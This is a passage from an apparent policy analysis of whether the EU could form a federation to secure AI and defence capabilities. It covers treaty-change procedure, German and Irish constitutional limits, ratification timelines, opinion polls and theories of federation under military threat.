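The EU can also pool resources with non-member countries. The EU sets the terms, usually with the approval of its member states, and the partner normally pays to take part. In late 2025 Canada agreed to join the EU's SAFE defence loan scheme for a fee of about €10 million. Talks with Britain failed at about the same time because the EU wanted far more money than Britain would pay.

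Partners may also lose access to the most sensitive work. British companies helped build Galileo, but after Britain left the EU they could no longer work on its encrypted service, which armed forces and emergency services use. A joint AI laboratory with outside partners would need to agree in advance who may use its models in a crisis and who keeps a copy if a partner leaves.

On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member. Gillies (2026), in *EU chief Ursula von der Leyen says she wants Canada to become*, reports that an "Alliance for the Future" would build on the EU-Canada trade agreement, CETA, and cover fields including AI, critical minerals, defence production and cybersecurity. Von der Leyen announced no budget for the alliance. She also suggested a European Security Council with Canada, Norway, Ukraine and Britain, according to Xinhua's *Von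 der Leyen proposes opening EU door to Canada* (2026).

The EU treaties do not provide for associate membership (The Irish Times, *EU opens door for Canada to become first associate member*, 2026). The EU could probably sign an association agreement instead, but the Council must approve this unanimously, and national parliaments may also have to ratify it. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, for about two weeks by refusing to let Belgium sign.

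Canada has metals, cheap hydropower, good AI researchers and a language model developer, Cohere. It would be a more equal partner than the United States, which leads Pax Silica and did not give Europe the access guarantee it wanted there. But Canada, like Europe, relies on American processors and cloud companies, and it sells most of its exports to the United States. If the United States cut off chips to both, Canada could help Europe only with electricity and minerals.

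### Would a coalition hold together?

Federalists can accept that coalitions build good aircraft and particle accelerators and still think coalitions are too weak for a confrontation with the United States or China. A coalition can't levy taxes, guarantee its members' loyalty in a crisis or stop them from leaving.

Money is the easiest of these problems to manage. Governments can promise contributions for several years, though each parliament can cut them later. Between 2016 and 2023, euro countries pooled close to €80 billion in levies on banks into a common fund for failing banks, using an EU law and an agreement outside the EU treaties. They could pool a charge on cloud services in a similar way if all of them agreed.

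It is harder to ensure in advance that governments will keep sharing in a crisis. When masks ran short in March 2020, France requisitioned them and Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to other EU countries. They relaxed these restrictions within weeks under pressure from the Commission. Governments might treat processors the same way during a cut-off, and an agreement to share JUPITER's time would be difficult to enforce if German hospitals needed the machine. A federation would not end this behaviour, since American states also bid against each other for medical equipment that spring, but a federal government could at least decide who used the machines it owned.

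The same limit applies to armies. The Dutch army has placed its combat brigades in German divisions, so the two countries train and plan together, but each government still decides whether its own soldiers will fight.

Partners sometimes leave. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983. Britain withdrew from the Airbus project before the 1969 agreement, but a British company stayed to build the wings, with German financial help. Both projects survived because the remaining partners could replace the money. An export-control coalition would be hurt much more by losing the Netherlands, ASML's home country, because no other member could replace ASML's machines.

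European Letter's *Draghi’s Pragmatic Federalism*, published by the Union of European Federalists, argues that small groups can create institutions with binding powers, and that these institutions will become more legitimate as they succeed. It cites the European Central Bank, which manages the currency used by hundreds of millions of people. The euro area also added institutions as it needed them. During the debt crisis it created a rescue fund that began work in 2012 and could lend up to €500 billion. In 2014 the central bank started supervising the largest banks.

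In June 2015 the European Central Bank refused to raise emergency lending to Greek banks, and Greece closed them for three weeks. Governments may hesitate to give an AI agency comparable power after seeing how tough a shared institution can be in a crisis.

The euro area's history also shows that pooling power can be slow and incomplete. Its members built the rescue fund 13 years after adopting the euro, when several governments were close to running out of money. They still have no common deposit insurance, which the Commission proposed in 2015. In December 2023 the Italian parliament rejected a reform of the rescue fund that all the other members had ratified. A coalition for AI could start small and grow stronger, but its members might agree to strengthen it only after a cut-off far worse than the one in June 2026, and by then it would be too late to order the processors.

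Export licences are a borderline case. The EU controls trade policy, so a qualified majority might create a central licensing office under the present treaties. Governments would probably object that decisions about sensitive technology concern national security, and the Court of Justice would have to settle the dispute. The table therefore lists a single licensing authority as something only a federation could be sure of having. Its second column covers what a qualified majority can do under the present treaties.

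| Power of a full federation | Ordinary EU law | Coalition | Only a federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for markets, cloud services and AI | Yes | Rarely needed, except on tax | Little |
| Tariffs and trade retaliation | Yes | No, only the EU may act | Trade and defence under one government |
| Data centres and laboratories | Partly, within the EU budget | Yes | Funding from federal taxes |
| Joint purchasing | Yes, if buyers volunteer | Yes | One buyer for federal ministries and armed forces |
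| Taxes | No | Partly, if every participant agrees | Taxes by majority vote |
| Borrowing | Partly, within limits that all members approve | Yes, with national guarantees | Large debts backed by federal taxes |
| Foreign policy and sanctions | Mostly no | Partly, through joint positions and some national measures | One policy by majority vote |
| Export licences | Common rules; a central office is legally uncertain | Partly, if national authorities coordinate | One authority, beyond legal doubt |
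| Investment screening | Common rules, national decisions | Partly, if national authorities coordinate | One authority |
| Armed forces | No | Partly, with joint units and equipment | One command that can deploy them |
| Intelligence | No | Partly, through voluntary sharing | One service |

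## Legal and political obstacles to a federation

To create a federal government, EU members would have to change the treaties, which an ordinary law cannot do. Every member state would have to ratify the change, including those that expect to lose from it. Whether Europe could federate in time therefore depends on governments, parliaments, courts and voters in 27 countries.

### From proposal to ratification

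A major change to the treaties follows the main procedure in Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union:

1. A government, the European Parliament or the Commission sends a proposal to the Council, which forwards it to the European Council and informs national parliaments.
2. The European Council decides by simple majority, or 14 of the 27 leaders, whether to examine it.
3. A convention of national and European politicians agrees on a recommendation by consensus. Leaders can skip this step for small changes if the European Parliament consents.
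4. National governments negotiate the final text at an intergovernmental conference. All of them must agree to it before they sign.
5. Every member state ratifies the treaty under its own constitution.

Fourteen leaders can start the process, but every country must ratify the treaty, so any one of them can block it. If at least 22 countries have ratified after two years and others are having difficulties, the European Council must discuss the matter, but it can't bring the treaty into force without the remaining ratifications.

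In November 2023 the European Parliament approved a wide-ranging set of treaty changes, hoping to open this procedure, according to the Union of European Federalists' *The Federalist Paper* (2024). National leaders have not called a convention. *När spelreglerna skrivs om*, a Swedish study from Sieps, says that the prospect of new members has revived the debate about treaty change but describes the main procedure as extensive and time-consuming. According to Chatham House, since 2009 leaders have considered deep reform too laborious and uncertain and have responded to crises with emergency measures instead.

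The founders of the United States bypassed a similar unanimity rule. Their first constitution required all 13 states to approve any amendment, but the convention of 1787 declared that nine would be enough to adopt a new constitution. Rhode Island did not ratify it until 1790. Willing EU countries could also sign a federal treaty among themselves, but the EU treaties would still bind them. They would need the other members' consent to replace their separate seats and votes in the EU with those of a single state.

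### Why majority voting first needs unanimity

The treaties also contain a passerelle clause, which lets the European Council move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting without a new treaty. But every leader has to agree, the European Parliament has to consent, and any national parliament can block the change within six months. The clause doesn't cover defence or new sources of EU revenue, so it can't provide the two powers that most distinguish a federation from today's EU.

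The unanimity rule protects countries that expect to lose later votes. If a majority could abolish vetoes, it could remove a government's veto as soon as that government tried to use it. The 11 governments that asked for more majority voting on foreign policy in September 2026 therefore have to persuade the other 16, probably by offering them something in return.

### The German court's Lisbon judgment

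Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved the Lisbon Treaty, the EU's last major reform, in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*. The judgment allows German politicians to transfer extensive powers to a union of sovereign states, but not to take Germany into a federation. Joining one would irrevocably give up sovereignty, so it requires "the directly declared will of the German people".

Germany would need a new constitution to join a European federal state, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). The current one, the Basic Law, lets the German people replace it but doesn't specify a procedure. Most lawyers would expect a referendum, and the Federal Republic has never held a nationwide one.

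The Basic Law still allows some closer integration. The judgment accepts a "political union" that exercises public authority jointly, even in areas at the core of a state's responsibilities, provided that Germany is free to leave and the EU cannot give itself new powers. The member states must also keep enough room to make their own decisions on essential matters, which the court says include armed force, taxes and borrowing. A joint buyer of cloud services would easily meet these conditions, but a federal government that could raise taxes and send German soldiers into battle by majority vote would not.

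The court also treats the passerelle as a treaty change. The German government may agree to use it only after both chambers of parliament have passed a law.

Schönberger (2009), in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, finds the court's argument strikingly at odds with its result, since the court approved the treaty after a long defence of national sovereignty. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, reads the judgment more simply in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*. He concludes that Germany will not halt integration, but that the Basic Law limits how far integration can go. The court could relax its position, but a government planning a federation could hardly rely on that.

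### Referendums in Ireland and Denmark

Ireland holds referendums on many EU treaties because of a lawsuit by one citizen, Raymond Crotty. *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland* (Cahill, 2023) describes how he obtained an injunction on Christmas Eve 1986 to stop the government from ratifying the Single European Act, which extended majority voting and foreign policy cooperation. The following year, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that parliament could approve the extension of majority voting, but it ruled by three to two that the government could not limit its own freedom in foreign policy without a referendum.

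Ireland can ratify some treaties without a referendum, as in 2012, when the court let parliament approve the euro area's rescue fund. But a federation would take over foreign policy completely, which goes much further than the cooperation that Crotty challenged. Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, then approved both in second votes.

In Denmark, five-sixths of the members of parliament must approve a bill that transfers powers to an international authority, according to International IDEA's *Legal provisions for mandatory referendums at national level*. If the bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. Parliament has 179 seats, so 30 members can prevent the bill from passing without a referendum.

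Denmark would probably have to amend its constitution to join a federation, because its Supreme Court held in 1998 that parliament may not transfer so much power that the country stops being an independent state. Two successive parliaments, with an election in between, would have to approve the amendment. It would then go to a referendum, where at least 40% of all eligible voters would have to vote yes.

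About ten governments planned referendums on the EU's proposed constitution in 2004. If each of ten votes had a 90% chance of passing, the chance of all ten passing would be only 35%. At 80% each, it would be 11%. These figures treat the votes as independent, although real votes influence each other. A lost referendum may also only cause a delay, because governments can hold a second vote, as Ireland did.

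### How long it would take

EU leaders began the last major overhaul of the EU's treaties with a declaration at Laeken in December 2001. A convention drafted a constitution, which governments signed in October 2004 and hoped to bring into force in November 2006. French and Dutch voters rejected it in spring 2005. Governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007.

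Irish voters then rejected that treaty too. According to the House of Commons Library (2009), the other governments offered Ireland concessions in a binding protocol, and the Czech and Polish governments waited for Ireland's second referendum before completing their own ratification. The treaty took effect in December 2009, eight years after Laeken.

The table applies the same pace to a federation, assuming that leaders begin in June 2027, just after the French presidential election.

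| Stage | Time it took, or should have taken, after Laeken | Federation would complete it in |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the convention | 2 months | August 2027 |
| Convention | 17 months | January 2029 |
| Government negotiations and signature | 15 months | April 2030 |
| Ratification as planned | 24 months | April 2032 |
| Ratification with lost votes and a rewritten treaty | 62 months | June 2035 |

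Even the earlier date is probably optimistic, because the 2004 constitution would have left the member states in control of their armies and taxes. A new federation would also need time to build a tax administration and combine the armed forces. The euro came into use almost seven years after governments signed the treaty that created it.

Five years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and eight years before that date it had not released GPT-2, whose text often drifted off its subject within a page. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centres will grow twelvefold between early 2026 and 2031, so most of that construction would be over before a federation could influence it. AI processors bought when the convention first met would be almost obsolete by April 2032.

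European governments can act much faster within the existing treaties. France and Germany proposed a recovery fund in May 2020, leaders agreed on it in July, and all 27 countries had ratified the borrowing by the end of May 2021. The EU sold the first bonds for the fund in June, 13 months after the proposal. Germany's Constitutional Court held up ratification for only a few weeks. But the fund was temporary and most governments expected to gain from it, whereas a federation would permanently take powers away from all of them.

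Political unions can also form quickly in unusual circumstances. East Germany joined West Germany less than 11 months after the Berlin Wall fell. But it joined an existing federation with a constitution, an army and a common language, and the EU has none of these.

### What Europeans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Europeans support a common defence, but pollsters usually ask about something much weaker than a federation. In Eurobarometer's *Public opinion in the European Union* (2026), a survey of about 26,400 people, eight in ten favoured a common security and defence policy among member states. Business AM's *Selon un sondage, sept Européens sur dix sont favorables à la création* (2026) reported in November on a poll in which seven in ten favoured a common European army.

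Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) surveyed 6,698 people online in six countries in March 2026. It asked whether they supported or opposed "a joint European military force that would operate alongside national armies", and whether Europe should depend less on other powers "even if that comes at a higher economic cost".

| Country | Supports a joint force | Wants self-reliance at a higher cost | Trusts American technology companies with personal data | Sees the United States as an ally or partner | Sees Russia as a threat |
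|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 83% | 93% | 13% | 28% | 77% |
| France | 60% | 86% | 13% | 30% | 69% |
| Germany | 71% | 91% | 9% | 34% | 72% |
| Italy | 72% | 73% | 15% | 33% | 51% |
| Poland | 65% | 89% | 38% | 58% | 92% |
| Spain | 77% | 94% | 14% | 30% | 74% |

These answers would help a government that wanted to buy European software or set up a joint brigade. They don't show that people would give up their national army, because respondents were told they would keep it. Respondents weren't told how much self-reliance would cost, and people agree to a cost more readily when they don't know how large it is. Even European technology companies were trusted by only 51%.

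Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe’s Call for Greater Independence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 73% of EU citizens wanted the Union to "go its own way" instead of staying as close to Washington as before, up from 63% in 2024. Going its own way could equally mean a federation or closer cooperation between governments.

Few pollsters have asked directly about a federation. When the Commission's surveys asked about a "federation of nation-states" in the early 2010s, a little under half agreed with the idea and about a third disagreed. More recently, the think tank ECFR based a study on 5,800 interviews in Britain and five EU countries. Political integration featured in 35% of people's visions of Europe's future, while only 13% wanted less Europe or no EU, according to Federalna's *Evropljani žele ujedinjenu Evropu* (2026). But 74% thought Europe was handling its challenges badly. ECFR's Pawel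 Zerka concludes that many people want a stronger Europe but can't see a credible way to get there.

Polls on EU membership are a better guide to how risky a referendum would be. In YouGov's *Survey Results* (2026), 75% of Danes, 71% of Spaniards and 63% of Germans would vote to stay in the EU. Only 48% would in France and Italy, where about a quarter want to leave and the rest are undecided, would not vote or would not answer. Joining a federation would be a much bigger step than staying in the EU. Voters can also change their minds during a campaign. At the start of 2005, around 60% of French voters with an opinion supported the EU constitution, but 55% voted against it in the referendum at the end of May.

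### Governments and parties with something to lose

Ireland collects more than a quarter of its tax revenue from companies, much of it from a few American ones. It would worry that a federal majority might raise corporate tax or move the revenue elsewhere. Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus have similar concerns. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden pay more into the EU budget than they receive, and would expect to pay still more into a federal one. The two groups' interests conflict because a federal tax on companies would reduce what the net payers had to contribute.

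Neutral countries would have to give up their neutrality, which their constitutions protect. Ireland's constitution bars it from joining an EU common defence, so its voters would also have to change that provision. Austria would almost certainly need a referendum, as it did before joining the EU.

Poland and the Baltic states have long trusted the United States to defend them more than they trust France or Germany. But favourable views of the United States among Europeans fell from 44% at the end of 2024 to 24% at the start of 2026, according to Debomy (2026), with particularly steep declines in several traditionally pro-American countries. In Denmark, which faced the threats over Greenland, YouGov puts the figure at 16%. Most Poles, however, still see the United States as an ally or partner, and their government would be reluctant to replace an American guarantee with one that depended on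 a majority vote in Europe.

Elections could change which governments use their vetoes. In April 2026 Hungarian voters ended the 16-year rule of Viktor Orbán, who had blocked EU foreign policy more often than any other leader. But a government that cooperates more with Brussels may still want to keep its veto.

The French presidential election in spring 2027 matters most, because a federation without France would lack Mistral and the EU's only nuclear weapons. Emmanuel Macron can't stand again, and the National Rally, which wants to return powers to national governments, has a realistic chance of winning. Italy, Spain and Poland are also due to elect parliaments in 2027, and each has large parties that oppose a federal Europe. Poland's president also has to ratify treaties. Karol Nawrocki, a nationalist, holds that office until August 2030, so on the timetable above the decision could fall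 to his successor.

### The objection from democratic consent

Jacek Saryusz-Wolski, an adviser to Nawrocki and a former vice-president of the European Parliament, makes a more fundamental objection. In The European Conservative's *Draghi presents federalisation not as a political choice*, he says that Draghi treated federation as a historical necessity in his Leuven speech and never mentioned asking citizens whether they want it. He argues that democracy works in nation states, however imperfectly, and that a federation would weaken it there and move decisions to European institutions that lack the same legitimacy.

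He also thinks the EU is already taking powers without permission, and cites its borrowing after the pandemic, the SAFE defence loans and its proposals for new revenue. In his view, each step becomes a precedent for the next, so member states could lose control of their budgets without ever voting for a federation. He adds that voting by population favours large states, and compares the result to the German Empire, which Prussia dominated.

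Some of these points are weak. Every member state ratified the pandemic borrowing. Federations such as the United States also give larger states more seats in one chamber of parliament. Saryusz-Wolski claims Europe would have to spend about 10% of its GDP on defence for decades, but adding the extra €250 billion a year estimated by Bruegel and the Kiel Institute to current spending gives about 3.5%.

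But his main objection is sound, and Europe's recent history supports it. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, and three years later their parliaments approved a treaty with much of the same content without another referendum. Draghi partly addressed this problem in his later speech in Aachen, where he said that countries should go ahead with their voters' approval.

In 2009 the German court raised the related difficulty that elections to the European Parliament don't let voters replace one government with another that has different policies, as voters in a democracy should be able to do. Votes also have unequal weight, because Germany has one member for about 870,000 people and Malta one for about 95,000. A federation could solve both problems with a government answerable to a parliament in which every vote counted equally. But Malta would then have a single seat in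 a parliament of today's size, which would make it harder to persuade the Maltese to accept a federation.

Federalists reply that dependence also takes choices away from voters. No European voted for the American order that suspended Fable 5, and the US Congress may soon decide what a Dutch company can sell to China. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Democratic Dilemma* (1994) that citizens have more influence over a small government, but a large one can deal with more of the problems that matter to them. They may therefore rationally accept less influence over a government that can do more.

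European Letter adds that European governments lose legitimacy when they promise action and don't deliver. Voters trust them less, which makes the next decision harder to carry out.

This reply is strongest where a federation would clearly restore a choice that voters have lost. A joint army might eventually do so by reducing Europe's need for American protection. The gain is much less certain for frontier models and advanced chips, because a federation would still depend on foreign suppliers for many years. Citizens would give up their national veto immediately in return for influence they might never gain. They could reasonably accept that exchange for defence and refuse it for AI, but only if governments let them vote on the two separately.

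### Do federations need a military threat?

Many federations formed when their members feared a common enemy. The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations result from a bargain between politicians. One side wants to extend its control but can't or won't do so by force. The other gives up some independence for protection from a military or diplomatic threat, or for a share in future conquests. The American states still feared Britain and Spain in 1787, and Canada's colonies united in 1867 partly because they feared the United States.

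Critics point out that almost every country has faced some threat, so it's easy to find one after a federation has formed. Meeting Riker's conditions also doesn't guarantee success. France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed a treaty for a European army in 1952, during the Korean War. By the time the French parliament voted on it in August 1954, Stalin had died and the war had ended, and a majority refused to debate the treaty further. The countries relied on NATO and American protection instead.

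*State-building and the European Union* (2022), by Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara, uses a similar idea to explain why the EU is a powerful regulator with little money and no soldiers. Wars forced earlier states to raise taxes and armies, whereas the EU grew by building a market, which mostly required laws and courts. On this view, the EU is unlikely to develop strong fiscal and military powers without a serious security threat.

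Many Europeans now see such a threat. Hallam (2025), in *Half of Europeans see high risk of war with Russia*, reports that just over half the people in a nine-country poll saw a high risk of war with Russia. Dormagen (2026), in *L’opinion publique européenne existe*, surveyed 6,141 people in all 27 member states and found that 58% think Russia is already at war with Europe. In the same survey, 47% doubt that the United States would defend an EU country under attack, while 43% believe it would.

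But Europeans don't agree on who threatens them most. In Cluster17's March poll, 92% of Poles and 51% of Italians saw Russia as a threat, while 51% of Spaniards and 13% of Poles said the same of the United States. Concern about security may therefore lead a Pole to want American troops to stay and a Spaniard to want Europe to manage without them. Dormagen also reports that 75% of Swedes but only 35% of Italians would join the army or encourage a relative to do so.

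So far the Russian threat has changed policy without producing a federation. Finland and Sweden responded to the invasion of Ukraine by joining NATO. In June 2022, Danish voters chose by two to one to join EU defence policy after almost 30 years outside it. Governments have also raised their own defence budgets and borrowed through SAFE. Each of these steps lets countries cooperate more closely while keeping the final say over their troops.

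An American withdrawal from NATO could change that, since it would leave Poland and the Baltic states without the protection they prefer. Losing access to AI models would be a much weaker reason to unite, because companies could replace many of the models within weeks. A sudden military threat could also make Europe more dependent on American technology for a while. Governments that expected an attack within two years would buy whatever worked immediately, as NATO did when it chose Palantir's Maven.
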